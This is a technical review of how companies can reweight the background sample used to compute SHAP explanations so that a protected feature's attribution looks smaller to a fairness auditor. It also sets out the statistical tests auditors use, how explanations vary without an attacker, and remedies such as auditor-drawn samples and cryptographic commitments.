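Percentage reductions can be compared across models whose attributions differ in size, but they don't show that size. Cutting an attribution from −0.30 to −0.15 is a 50% reduction, yet the feature still accounts for a large difference in outcomes. Cutting one from −0.010 to −0.001 is a 90% reduction, but an auditor might have ignored the original attribution anyway. The measure also ignores sign, so a change from −0.10 to +0.02 counts the same as one from −0.10 to −0.02, although the first makes the model look slightly biased in the other direction.

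The units also vary between experiments. In Laberge's charts, the outputs of the gradient-boosted models run from about −8 to 2 for Marketing and from about −10 to 10 for Communities. These can't be probabilities, so they must be log-odds. The attributions for these models therefore add up to the difference between the groups' average log-odds, not to the demographic parity gap in the table. A 50% cut in log-odds isn't necessarily a 50% cut in probability.

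A change of rank is closer to what a reader of the chart will notice, particularly if the chart shows only the top few features. Hwang and colleagues' attack, which regroups feature values, searched for the grouping that lowered the protected feature's rank the most. But a feature's rank also depends on the other features' attributions. If five features have almost the same attribution, a tiny change can move one of them four places.

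A large cut in a feature's attribution may also leave its rank unchanged. In the hiring model with equal numbers of A and B men, sex and referral are tied for second place at −0.1, behind qualification at −0.2. After the company changes the weights to 90% and 10%, the attribution of sex shrinks by 80%, but the two features are still tied for second place.

The Adult example is also the most dramatic of the eight attacks Laberge shows in detail, two for each dataset. It is the only one in which the sensitive feature ranked first before the attack. In the random forest trained on the same data, gender started third, behind marital status and relationship. Race started second or third on COMPAS, age third or fourth on Marketing, and the share of white residents fourth in both models on Communities.

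Neither measure shows whether the company would have passed the audit. The auditor in the scenario objects to a "large negative" attribution, but "large" is never defined. Depending on the limit, a 20% cut might be enough, or even a 50% cut might be too small.

The cuts in the eight examples were more than sampling noise. The confidence interval around each manipulated attribution excluded the honest estimate, as it did in the hiring model.

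### Brute force and the genetic algorithm

The simplest alternative is to draw many samples without reweighting the records and send the one that gives the smallest attribution. Laberge and colleagues call this brute force. They gave it as much computing time as their own method needed to find its weights, between 30 and 180 seconds. Brute force reduced the attribution less than their method did on all four datasets.

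Drawing more random samples would not have helped much. The best of 1,000 is typically about 3.2 standard errors from the true value, and the best of a million about 4.9. In the hiring model with equal numbers of A and B men and samples of 200, the standard error is 0.007. The company could expect to move the attribution from −0.1 to about −0.08 with a thousand samples and to about −0.07 with a million. Reweighting moves the center of the distribution, so even the first sample is likely to have the attribution the company wants.

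For a small cut, brute force can still be good enough, and it needs no optimization.

The genetic algorithm edits records instead of selecting them. On the real datasets, it ran for up to 400 rounds, but the researchers stopped it early if the auditor's tests detected the manipulation ten times in a row. It was stopped quickly on Marketing and Communities. The researchers suspect this is because those datasets have many features (20 and 98, respectively), which makes it harder to edit records without making them unrealistic. On Adult, the tests detected the manipulation less often, but the largest reduction was only about 15%, even after two and a half hours.

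In the artificial hiring study, the genetic algorithm could shrink the attribution of sex to about 0.05 in absolute value before the tests detected the manipulation. After 90 rounds, they detected it every time.

This comparison is a little unfair to the genetic algorithm, which had no penalty for unusual outputs and so wasn't designed to pass this test. The results show that some kind of penalty is essential, but not how well edited records would do if the attacker added one.

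### Three related features at once

An auditor of the Adult model might check marital status and relationship as well as gender, since the relationship value "wife" directly reveals a person's gender. If the company hides the attribution of gender but leaves large attributions for these two other features, the auditor may still conclude that the model treats women differently.

Laberge and colleagues therefore tried to shrink the total of the three absolute attributions. Each background record now has three per-record attributions. The method flips their signs where necessary, so that a positive number always means a contribution to the disparity, and adds them up. The new objective is

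$$\min_{\omega}\;\sum_{j}\omega_j\sum_{s\in S}\beta_s\,\psi_j^{(s)}+\lambda\,W(\mathcal B,\mathcal B_\omega)$$

where *S* is the set of sensitive features and βₛ is the sign of each one's honest attribution. This is still linear in the weights, so the same algorithm can solve it.

The experiment used three random forests and three gradient-boosted models, each trained on a different split of the Adult data. All three features had large negative attributions before the attack. Two of these attributions shrank considerably, while the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative.

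The objective allows an individual attribution to grow in size because it concerns only the total size of the attributions. For example, two attributions of −0.06 can become −0.02 and −0.08, which reduces the total from 0.12 to 0.10. The company could prevent such growth by adding a separate limit for each feature, but every extra condition leaves fewer suitable records to choose from.

This is one of the paper's more encouraging results for an auditor, because features that share information with gender seem hard to hide all at once, at least in this dataset. But the evidence is limited, since it comes from six models and a method the researchers call preliminary.

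### Limits and later work

These experiments used only tables with named columns, and the sensitive feature always had two values. The company manipulated only the background sample. The results therefore don't show how well the attack would work on images or text, or how much more a company could achieve by choosing both samples.

The method also applies only to interventional Shapley values, because the flow network needs an objective that is linear in the weights. A company might still be able to manipulate conditional values with a different algorithm, which the researchers leave to future work.

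Most of the evidence comes from this one research group. Its code is public, but no independent team appears to have published a replication. Laberge reports the same 46 attacks in the thesis, with more explanation but no new runs. Baniecki and Biecek, whose method was the basis for the genetic algorithm, describe the attack in their survey as an improvement on their earlier work but did not test it again.

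The closest later experiments are by Lafargue and colleagues, who also reweighted real records, but to fake the disparate impact ratio rather than an attribution. Their checker was harder to fool because it could compare the records' features as well as the model's decisions. On the Adult data, the ratio was 0.30 before reweighting. With samples of about 500 records, reweighting could raise it to 0.54 without failing any test, still far below the usual threshold of 0.8. With about 1,000 records, the limit was 0.42. On another census dataset, where the ratio started at 0.67, reweighting raised it to 0.94 with a 10% sample of the data and to 0.83 with a 20% sample. Laberge and colleagues found similarly wide variation between datasets for attributions.

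## Can an auditor detect the manipulation?

Whether an auditor can detect the manipulation depends mainly on what data the auditor can compare the sample with. Laberge and colleagues gave their auditor the model's outputs for everyone but the features of only the people in the samples, and the auditor's tests rarely caught the reweighting. Lafargue and colleagues gave the checker the full dataset, which left a company very little room to cheat undetected on some datasets but plenty on others.

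### Two tests on the outputs

The auditor in the first study uses two statistical tests. One is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which Fukuchi and colleagues also used for their lender. The auditor draws its own random sample of *M* men from the full list of outputs and compares it with the *M* men the company sent:

$$KS=\max_t\big|\hat F_{\text{own}}(t)-\hat F_{\text{sent}}(t)\big|$$

Here *F̂*(*t*) is the share of a sample with an output of *t* or lower. The other is the Wald test, which looks only at the average:

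$$Z=\frac{\bar f_{\text{sent}}-\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt M}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the men's outputs.

The auditor runs both tests on the men and on the women, which makes four tests. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest company could fail at least one of them up to 20% of the time. The auditor therefore applies a Bonferroni correction, dividing the 5% by four, so that each test has a 1.25% chance of a false alarm. With 200 people in each sample, the KS test then raises an alarm at a gap of 0.16, and the Wald test at a difference of about 2.5 standard errors.

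(The paper's pseudocode applies the Wald test to the auditor's own random sample, which would reveal nothing about the company. This must be a slip, because the appendix applies it to the submitted sample.)

In the hiring model with four kinds of men, one reweighting cuts the attribution of sex to −0.02 while keeping the average output at 0.6, so the Wald test is useless against it. But the shares of men with outputs of 0.2 and 1.0 each fall from 25% to 9%. Both gaps are 0.16, right at the alarm level, so the KS test would catch about 80% of such samples.

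The auditor already has every man's output, so it could compare the submitted outputs with the full list instead of drawing its own sample. This would remove one source of random error and lower the alarm level from 0.16 to about 0.11, the same gain as doubling both samples. In this example, the test would then detect nearly every manipulated sample.

### What the tests caught

Laberge and colleagues first checked that the detector doesn't flag honest companies too often. They ran it 1,000 times on samples drawn uniformly at random. The false alarm rate was between 3.8% and 5.0%, depending on the dataset and the type of model, which was within the 5% limit in every case. This test did not measure how well the detector catches manipulation.

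The paper reports that the audit was "consistently unable to detect the fraud" in the reweighted samples. This is expected because the company's search keeps only weights with an alarm rate below 10%.

The tests often detected the records edited by the genetic algorithm, though the paper's phrase "systematic fraud detections" overstates the results on the Adult data. None of these tests used the edited features, so they could detect an edit only through its effect on the outputs.

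### A test the company has already taken

An alarm from this detector is weak evidence of manipulation. The detector flags about 5% of honest samples and up to about 10% of manipulated ones, so it misses at least about 90% of the manipulated samples. If one company in ten cheats, at most about 18% of the alarms will be correct.

These rates assume that the company knows which tests to expect. Lafargue and colleagues call this "a reasonable legal assumption", and it seems right for any audit with published rules. Related audits have the same weakness. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Welch's *t*-test, a standard comparison of two averages, failed to flag training data that a company had forged to pass an audit.

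The company needs to run the tests itself, because a small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee that it will pass them. Suppose it moves 20% of the weight from men with outputs just below 0.5 to men with outputs just above it. The Wasserstein distance is tiny, but the KS gap is 0.2. The theorem by Fukuchi and colleagues, which uses the Wasserstein distance to bound a KS detector's success, excludes this case by assuming that the data has no dense clumps. Model outputs often have such clumps, for example when a small decision tree gives thousands of people the same score.

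An auditor could add checks that the company doesn't expect. It could count repeated records, which very uneven weights tend to produce. It could also compare the sample's ages or zip codes with public statistics. The published detector does neither. A company that learned of these checks could limit each record's weight and keep the ages consistent with the public statistics, though each extra condition would leave it less freedom to change the attribution.

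But no test on outputs alone can tell A men from B men, however large the sample is.

### Seven tests against the full dataset

The supervisory authority described by Lafargue and colleagues can also compare features, because it can demand the full dataset. It measures how far a sample is from that dataset with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The KL divergence is infinite if the sample contains a record that doesn't exist in the data. The MMD compares how similar records are within each set and between the two sets. For a similarity function *k*, it is

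$$MMD^2=\mathbb E\,k(x,x')+\mathbb E\,k(z,z')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(x,z)$$

where *x* and *x*′ come from the sample and *z* and *z*′ from the full data. If both have the same distribution, the terms cancel.

The authority applies each of the three measures twice, once to complete records and once to only the sensitive feature and the model's decision. A KS test on the decisions brings the total to seven tests.

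Even an honestly drawn sample differs a little from the full data, so the authority needs to know how much difference is normal. It draws many random samples of the same size, measures each one's distance from the full data, and flags the company's sample if its distance falls outside the range that covers 95% of the random samples. This works for any distance measure and adjusts to the sample size.

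This detector flags a company that fails any one of its tests, and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, so it could flag an honest company up to 35% of the time. The real figure must be lower because the tests overlap, but it is probably well above the 5% that the other study allowed for all its tests together. Some of this detector's apparent strength comes from accepting a higher false alarm rate.

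### How much manipulation got through

The company in this study wants to raise the disparate impact ratio rather than shrink an attribution. Some of its methods reuse real records, either by giving them exponential weights or by replacing some records with copies of others. The rest edit records, either by nudging a person's features until the model's decision changes or by changing the recorded sensitive feature or decision.

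Lafargue and colleagues tried these methods on 5,000 people from the Adult data and 20,000 from each of six other datasets. Five of those six come from US census data, and the other is artificial data about bank account fraud. The company submitted 10% or 20% of the records. It first aimed for a perfect ratio of 1 and drew 100 samples. If none of them passed all seven tests, it lowered its target by 0.05 and tried again.

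For each kind of method, the table shows the highest ratio that went undetected. "None" means that no undetected sample improved on the honest ratio.

| Dataset | Honest ratio | Real records, 10% sample | Real records, 20% sample | Edited records, 10% sample | Edited records, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 | None | None |
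| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | None | None | None |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Bank fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 | None | None |

The company could reach the usual legal threshold of 0.8 on only three of the seven datasets. Income and travel time started fairly close to it. The third, bank fraud, started at 0.35, but its model flags only about 1% of accounts. A sample of 2,000 therefore contains about 20 flagged accounts, and changing a few of them can greatly change the ratio. An attribution that depends on a few extreme background records might be just as easy to fake.

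The KL divergence explains most of the pattern. To reach 0.8 on the employment data, the company had to accept at least 0.04 nats of evidence per record, or about 80 nats in a sample of 2,000, which is overwhelming evidence. On the income, travel time and bank fraud data, the evidence per record rounds to zero.

In the attribution experiments, a manipulation counted as undetected only if at least 90% of the company's trial samples passed the tests. Here, one in 100 was enough, because the company can run the tests itself and submit only a sample that passes. Even if the tests caught 95% of manipulated samples, a company that drew 100 of them would have a 99% chance of finding one that passed. In practice, where the company succeeded, it needed a median of four draws and an average of about 11.

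In the two-sample KS test, the auditor draws its own sample at random, so the company can't be sure in advance that its submission will pass. Comparing the submission with the full list of outputs is more sensitive, but the company can fully predict the result.

### The effect of sample size

Lafargue and colleagues conclude that increasing the sample size is the most effective way to limit manipulation. Doubling it lowered the best undetected ratio on every dataset, with the largest drop on bank fraud. On the public coverage data, it eliminated the small gain the company had made with the 10% sample.

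They found an even larger effect with photographs. They trained three neural networks to predict whether people would call a face attractive, with heavy makeup as the sensitive feature. Without manipulation, the ratio was about 0.35. With a 10% sample, the company could raise it to at least 0.7 without detection, and usually to 0.95 or more. With a 20% sample, the ratio stayed below 0.7 in every case.

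A larger sample makes it harder to pass off a biased draw as chance. For the KS test of Laberge and colleagues, the alarm level would fall from 0.16 with 200 people per sample to 0.07 with 1,000. Their main experiments all used 200, so we don't know how quickly the attack on attributions weakens as the sample grows. If the company could find enough people like A and B, whose outputs are the same, this attack would certainly weaken more slowly than the attack on the fairness ratio.

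Larger audits also help against a company that swaps its model after the audit, though for a different reason. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, assume that the new model must give the same answers as the old one for everyone the auditor checked. Each additional person checked therefore leaves the company one fewer answer it can change. This too limits manipulation but doesn't eliminate it.

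### Which tests did the work

The KL tests mattered most against edited records. On the employment, public coverage and bank fraud data, they rejected every sample the editing methods produced. An edited record usually doesn't exist in the full data, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The Wasserstein distance is much less sensitive to these edits, because a slightly altered record is still close to a real one.

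The MMD tests added almost nothing. Without them, the best undetected ratio for bank fraud with a 20% sample rose from 0.80 to 0.85. For the other datasets, the best ratio for reused records changed by at most 0.03, within the random variation between runs.

Methods that reuse real records did best overall, as they had in the attribution experiments.

### Fukuchi's method against a better-informed checker

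Fukuchi and colleagues concluded that this kind of fraud is very difficult to detect. Lafargue and colleagues applied their seven tests to the same method, using only the Adult data because the method was too slow for the larger datasets. They generated 10,000 samples with different sizes and target approval rates. Only five of the 10% samples passed, all with a target approval rate of 25%, and none of the 20% samples did. The best undetected ratio was 0.47, compared with 0.54 for the newer methods.

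The comparison puts the older method at a disadvantage, as the researchers acknowledge, because that method is always set to make the groups perfectly equal and can't target a smaller improvement that would be easier to hide. The reported distances are also hard to trust. The paper gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.00 for the joint distribution of the sensitive feature and the decision, but raising the ratio from 0.30 to 0.8 necessarily changes that distribution.

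Even so, five out of 10,000 is striking for a method its inventors thought was nearly undetectable. The original detector had data on 200 applicants without the decisions made about them, while the new one had everyone's features and decisions. An auditor with more data can easily detect a fraud that another would almost always miss.

### From fairness ratios to attributions

These results don't carry over directly to Shapley explanations. A company has to change how often each group receives a favorable decision to fake a fairness ratio, and four of the seven tests use only groups and decisions. But it can fake an attribution by changing only the other features, leaving groups and decisions as they are. Those four tests would then find little or nothing, and the authority would have to rely on the three that use complete records.

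The KL test may be the least useful of the three. If no two people in the data are identical, every sample of *m* different people out of *n* has a divergence of exactly ln(*n*/*m*), regardless of who is chosen. A KL test on the raw records would therefore detect invented or repeated people but not a biased choice among real ones. The other two tests are sensitive to such a choice, but Fukuchi and colleagues found tests on many features at once very weak.

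Techniques for catching false outputs don't help either. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes an auditor that includes some queries whose answers it can verify. The auditor's chance of catching the company rises with the number of falsified outputs and the number of these checks. A company that reweights the background data falsifies no outputs, so it would pass every check.

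An authority with the full dataset and access to the model can use a better test than these general ones. It can compute the sensitive feature's attribution for every man and check whether the average in the company's sample is plausible for a random draw. The company can't evade this test by optimizing its sample, because the test measures the same average the company wants to change. In the hiring model with equal numbers of A and B men and a sample of 200, flagging averages more than two standard errors from the full-data average would prevent the company from moving the attribution closer to zero than about −0.086, compared with an honest value of −0.1.

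Neither study tried this, and nobody appears to have run feature-based tests on the reweighted samples of Laberge and colleagues or measured how much the samples' features differ from the full population's. An auditor might also know two or three features of everyone, such as age and job title, without seeing the complete records. This intermediate case is also untested. How much those features would help depends on whether they interact with the sensitive one, which the auditor may not know when deciding what to request.

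## How much explanations vary without an attacker

An honest company that draws a new background sample gets a somewhat different explanation, so an auditor needs to know how much chance alone can change an attribution. Hwang and colleagues have measured this most fully. They explained the same predictions of the same models several times and called the disagreement between the results "explanation multiplicity".

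### Five runs of each explanation

The study uses four datasets. German Credit and Give Me Some Credit are about loan risk, Diabetes is about the onset of the disease, and ACS Income is about which Virginia residents earn more than $50,000. The researchers trained five types of model on each dataset: decision trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees, ordinary neural networks, and the FT-Transformer, a neural network that applies the design behind language models to tables.

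For every test record, they drew 100 background records at random from the training data and computed the attributions, using KernelSHAP for the main results. They did this with five random seeds (a seed is the number that starts a program's random draws). Five runs make ten pairs of runs, so the 9,000 test records of Give Me Some Credit gave 90,000 comparisons. In separate runs, they kept the explainer's seed fixed and retrained the model with new seeds.

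### Three measures of disagreement

Euclidean distance measures how much the attributions themselves have changed between two runs:

$$\|\phi-\phi'\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\phi_i-\phi_i')^2}$$

The top-three Jaccard distance ignores the sizes. It compares only *T* and *T*′, the sets of three features with the largest attributions (in absolute value) in each run:

$$J(T,T')=1-\frac{|T\cap T'|}{|T\cup T'|}$$

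This is 0 if the sets match in any order, 0.5 if one feature has changed, 0.8 if two have, and 1 if all three have.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the whole rankings but gives the top places more weight. If *A*_ℓ is the share of the first ℓ features that two rankings have in common, the distance is

$$1-\mathrm{RBO}=1-\Big[p^d+(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell\Big],\qquad p=1-\frac1d$$

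Suppose a model has five features, and one run gives them attributions of 0.100, 0.060, 0.031, 0.030 and 0.010. A second run swaps the third and fourth values. The Euclidean distance is a negligible 0.0014, but one of the top three features has changed, so the Jaccard distance is 0.5. The RBO distance is only 0.04, because the swap is in the middle of the ranking. Swapping first and second place instead would give an RBO distance of 0.2 and a Jaccard distance of 0.

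To judge whether a distance is large, Hwang and colleagues compared it with distances between randomly generated explanations. For Euclidean distance, the random explanations divide a total of 0.4 among the features, and the top third of features receive 60% to 80% of it on average. For the two rank measures, the researchers shuffled one ranking twice, with bigger changes less likely (a Mallows model). They tried several settings and used the smallest average distance as their threshold.

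### Stable sizes, unstable ranks

By Euclidean distance, the explanations seemed almost perfectly stable. The share of comparisons above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. The rankings were much less stable, especially for the FT-Transformer:

| Dataset | Features | Records explained | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs with a different leading feature | Records with more than one leading feature in five runs |
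|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 9,192 | 24% | – | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On German Credit and Diabetes, most changes were swaps between features ranked near third, and the top feature rarely changed. On Give Me Some Credit, the most important feature differed between two runs without an attacker almost as often as it matched. On that dataset, 23% to 42% of comparisons exceeded the rank-biased overlap threshold for the decision tree and the two types of neural network.

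The difference between 0% and 49% is largely due to the thresholds. For ten features, the researchers' formula gives a Euclidean threshold of about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations from random samples were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those computed with the full background, so almost none could have exceeded that threshold. But the Jaccard threshold is so low (0.298 on German Credit) that a single changed feature is enough to exceed it.

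The random rankings are also less stable than the real ones. Even at the mildest setting, the Mallows formula implies that two shuffled rankings have different top threes about 57% of the time, so the 24% to 49% in the table does not show that SHAP does worse than chance. These figures are best read as how often a rerun would change the three features an applicant is told about.

Near-ties probably explain why a tiny change in an attribution's size can change its rank so much. Only 6.7% of the people in Give Me Some Credit became seriously delinquent, and many of the attributions are small and close together. Hwang and colleagues consider this explanation consistent with their results but have not shown that near-ties are the cause.

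A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation either. The FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet no two of the five runs produced the same top three features. Savings ranked from first to fourth, credit history from third to eleventh, and the number of existing credits from second to eleventh. No feature reached the top three in more than three runs. This applicant is an extreme case. The median applicant had three features that reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

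### Which random draws are responsible

When there are many features, KernelSHAP samples which combinations of them to test, so the combinations, like the background, can vary between runs. Its seed setting doesn't control all of this randomness. Hwang and colleagues therefore warn that their comparisons don't isolate the effect of the background.

The warning matters most for German Credit. Its 16 features have 65,536 combinations, of which the program tested about 1,000. When the researchers used all 790 training records as the background, so that the background couldn't vary, the top three features still changed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons for the two types of neural network. The other three datasets have few enough features for the program to test every combination, so the background probably accounts for nearly all the variation in their explanations. On Diabetes, the disagreement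 fell to zero with the full background.

The problem is worse with hundreds of features. On a heart rhythm dataset with 278 features, the top three differed in about 80% of comparisons, but here the program could test only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

Conditional Shapley values also varied between runs. On Diabetes, the top three features matched in 84% of pairs of runs with conditional values and 77% with interventional ones, averaged over two neural networks. The two methods used different sampling settings, so this small difference doesn't show that conditioning itself makes explanations more consistent.

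On the two small datasets, retraining the model changed explanations more than redrawing the background did, with some exceptions; on the two large ones, it changed them less. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a similar test of retraining alone. The researchers trained 50 models on the same data with different seeds and compared the features' SHAP rankings on a fixed test set. The order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable, and this rose to 37% when the split between training and test data also changed. An auditor who compares explanations from before and after retraining could therefore easily mistake the effect of retraining for manipulation of the background.

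### Larger backgrounds

For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features changed in 49% of explanations with a background of 100 records and in 19% with 1,600. The sampling error of the attributions should shrink by a factor of four over that range, so the rankings improved somewhat more slowly than the attributions.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) had earlier studied the same question in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*. They trained a neural network to predict deaths among intensive-care patients and explained its predictions for 13,476 admissions. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 random backgrounds and measured how much the explanations varied. The total variance of the attributions across all variables fell by a factor of about 13 from the smallest size to the largest, compared with the factor of ten predicted by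 theory.

They also ranked the variables by their total absolute attribution over all patients, divided each ranking into quarters, and measured how well the quarters matched between runs (here 1 means identical membership):

| Background records | Most important quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Least important quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
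| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Yuan and colleagues call this pattern a U-shape and conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably than those in between. Part of the pattern would arise in any ranking, because a variable in a middle quarter can move up or down into another quarter, while one in the top or bottom quarter can move in only one direction. The exact order of the variables was much less stable than their quarters, even with 1,000 records. The study covers one dataset and one model.

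Hwang and colleagues drew every random background from the same training data and still got different leading features, so matching the training distribution isn't enough to keep explanations stable when the background sample is small. *RelShap* (2026) claims that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect as long as it has the same distribution as the training data. That may be true of two large datasets, but *RelShap* offers no measurement to support it.

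### Stable explanations that miss the reference

Summarizing the background with k-means nearly eliminated the variation between runs, but the explanations were further from those computed with the full training data. On Give Me Some Credit, the Euclidean distance from this reference was three to eight times as large as with random samples. The top three features differed from the reference in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model.

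The neural network figures call for caution because some of the sampled and reference explanations came from runs in which the model's outputs didn't match. The decision tree doesn't have this problem, and its results are more striking. Its top three differed from the reference 89% of the time with k-means and 6% of the time with random samples.

This can happen with the hiring model. SHAP's k-means function averages the records in a cluster and rounds each feature to the nearest value in the data. Suppose a cluster contains three men, one with only a qualification (A), one with only a referral (B) and one with both (C). Two of the three have a qualification and two have a referral, so both averages round up and the cluster center is another C. For the woman with neither, the attribution of sex is −0.2 against this center but averages −0.13 against the three real men. Every rerun that finds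 the same cluster will repeat this error.

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, tested a related method that uses real records as cluster centers. It didn't consistently represent the data's distribution better than random sampling did. They believe this is why it often led to larger errors in the explanations.

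An auditor can't take agreement between reruns as evidence that the background is representative. A reweighted background would pass the same check, because repeated samples from it would all reduce the sensitive feature's attribution by about the same amount.

### Different honest definitions

Analysts can also disagree in good faith about what an absent feature should mean. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compares eight versions of Shapley values on five risk datasets. Filling in absent features with values from real records gave similar rankings whether the values all came from the same record or each came from a different one. Filling them in with zeros gave rankings that didn't align with either.

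The researchers then showed the explanations to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, in 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably made decisions more accurate, but several made participants more confident. An explanation based on a single average record raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% compared with no explanation. People who read these explanations may therefore feel surer of a decision without noticing that another reasonable background would have given a different reason for it.

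### One applicant or a whole group

Averaging attributions over many explained records usually reduces the error from randomly sampling the background data. A background record that raises a feature's attribution for one applicant may lower it for another, so these errors partly cancel. All applicants are normally compared with the same background sample, so the errors cancel less when that sample shifts their attributions in similar ways.

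Suppose we explain a fixed group of *n* people, each person's attribution has a standard error of σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The standard error of the group's average is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With σ = 0.02, a correlation of 0.1 and 200 people, the group's standard error is about 0.0065, a third of the standard error for one person. The most favorable of 1,000 random backgrounds typically gives an attribution 3.2 standard errors from the true value, so a company that picked it could move one person's attribution by about 0.065 but the group's by only 0.02. If the true attribution were −0.06 in both cases, the company could remove it for the individual but only reduce it by a third for the group.

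If the correlation is 1, averaging doesn't help at all. This is true of the hiring model, because comparing with a man without a referral instead of a man with one raises the attribution of sex by the same 0.2 for every woman. None of these studies measured the correlation on real data, so we don't know how much protection a group average usually provides.

Brute force worked poorly on the group attributions that Laberge and colleagues tested, but results from Yuan and colleagues suggest that group rankings can still change by chance. With 100 background records, a similarity of 0.90 implies that the most important quarter of features differed in about three in ten pairs of runs. Yuan and colleagues rank features by summing absolute values, so positive and negative errors can't cancel as they do in a signed average.

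### Chance against deliberate selection

To change a single applicant's explanation, a company may not need to reweight the background data. Across five runs without manipulation, the leading feature differed between runs for 68% of the people in Give Me Some Credit. A lender that didn't want to name a particular feature first could rerun the explanation and keep a different result. Baniecki and colleagues mention this danger in empirical research as "random seed/state hacking". On German Credit and Diabetes, it would have worked for only about one person in ten.

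This kind of selection is hard to prove in an individual case because the background is a random sample and an honest company could have obtained the same explanation. Tests for a biased sample would rarely flag it.

Chance is a less plausible excuse for changes in group attributions. It can't plausibly explain the cut from −0.1 to −0.02 in the hiring model, for example. A change of rank is weaker evidence of manipulation. In the best-known attack, gender fell from first to sixth place, but features with similar attributions can move that far between honest runs for a single person. The comparison is approximate because nobody appears to have measured honest variation and the effect of reweighting on the same model and data.

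Picking seeds leaves a detectable pattern if a company does it often. Without seed picking, errors should fall on either side of the full-data value about equally often. If a lender draws five separate backgrounds for each applicant and always reports the most favorable result, about 97% of its reported attributions will err in its favor, because all five draws err against it only about once in 32 times. An auditor with the full background could detect this from a few dozen explanations, even though no single explanation looks suspicious.

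## Ways to prevent or limit the manipulation

The reweighting attack depends on the company choosing the background records, so the obvious remedy is to have someone else choose them. This would take very little effort in the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe.

### Letting the auditor draw the sample

In that audit, the auditor already has a list of everyone's sex and model output. If the company numbers the rows, the auditor can pick 100 of the men at random and ask for their records. The company reveals no more personal data than before, and the calculation takes no longer. The company's chosen weights become useless, because it learns which men's records to send only after the auditor has picked them.

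A dishonest company could still send the wrong person's record. If the auditor asks for row 712, which describes a man like B (referral, no qualification), the company could send the features of a man like A (qualification, no referral). The auditor can run the model on those features and compare the result with the list, but the model outputs 0.6 for both men, so this check would not detect the swap.

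An auditor who gathers reference data independently avoids this problem. *Confidential Guardian* (2025), which is about proving that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, says that data the provider has never seen makes for a stronger test but may cost the auditor more to get. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) adds that a dishonest auditor could rig the result with data of its own. Its method lets the company choose the data for an initial certificate, then checks fairness on the queries that real clients send. An auditor of Shapley explanations could likewise draw the background from people the deployed model has scored, though only after the model has made decisions about them.

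### Committing to the data first

An easier way to stop swaps is a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from a record and a secret random number. The code reveals nothing about the record, and the company can't later find a different record that matches it. If the company publishes a code for every row before the draw, it has to produce the real row 712 when the auditor asks for it.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use commitments in this way for a different purpose. A company commits to its training records, publishes the codes in sorted order, and only then uses a public source of random bits to decide the order in which training uses the records. The same steps could produce a background sample:

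1. The company publishes commitments to the model and to every record, along with each person's sex and output.
2. After a deadline, a public source releases a random seed.
3. The seed determines which 100 men form the background, and anyone can repeat the draw.
4. The company reveals those records to the auditor, who checks them against the codes.

Neither side controls the sample, so the company is also safe from an auditor who might pick unfavorable records.

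The seed should come from outside the company. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also describe a version that derives the random bits from a hash function, with no public source. If a background sample were drawn this way, the company could keep changing its secret random numbers until the resulting codes gave it a convenient draw. This is the same brute-force attack, which can be enough for a small cut.

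Luck and colleagues show that a provider who sees the audit data before committing to a model can build one that behaves well only on that data. They examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. In their remedy, the provider first commits to a model, the auditor then draws fresh data, and the provider proves that the model meets the standard on that data. When the standard is a maximum error rate, an audit with 10,000 records has at most a 0.1% chance of failing a model within the limit or passing one that exceeds it by more than 4 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 2 points takes 40,000 records.

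The same kind of bound applies to an attribution with a fixed foreground if we multiply the sample size by the square of the range of the per-record attributions. In the hiring model, these attributions span 0.2, so a sample of 400 men is enough instead of 10,000. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, the attributions could span 2 in the worst case, which would require a sample of 40,000.

A commitment prevents the provider from changing the data later, but it doesn't show that the data is real. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that their system does not protect against a provider who manipulates the data itself. In the hiring example, the company could commit to 1,000 invented men like A. Their outputs would all be 0.6, as expected, and every random draw would give sex an attribution of zero. To detect this, the auditor would have to check some of the sampled records against application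 forms.

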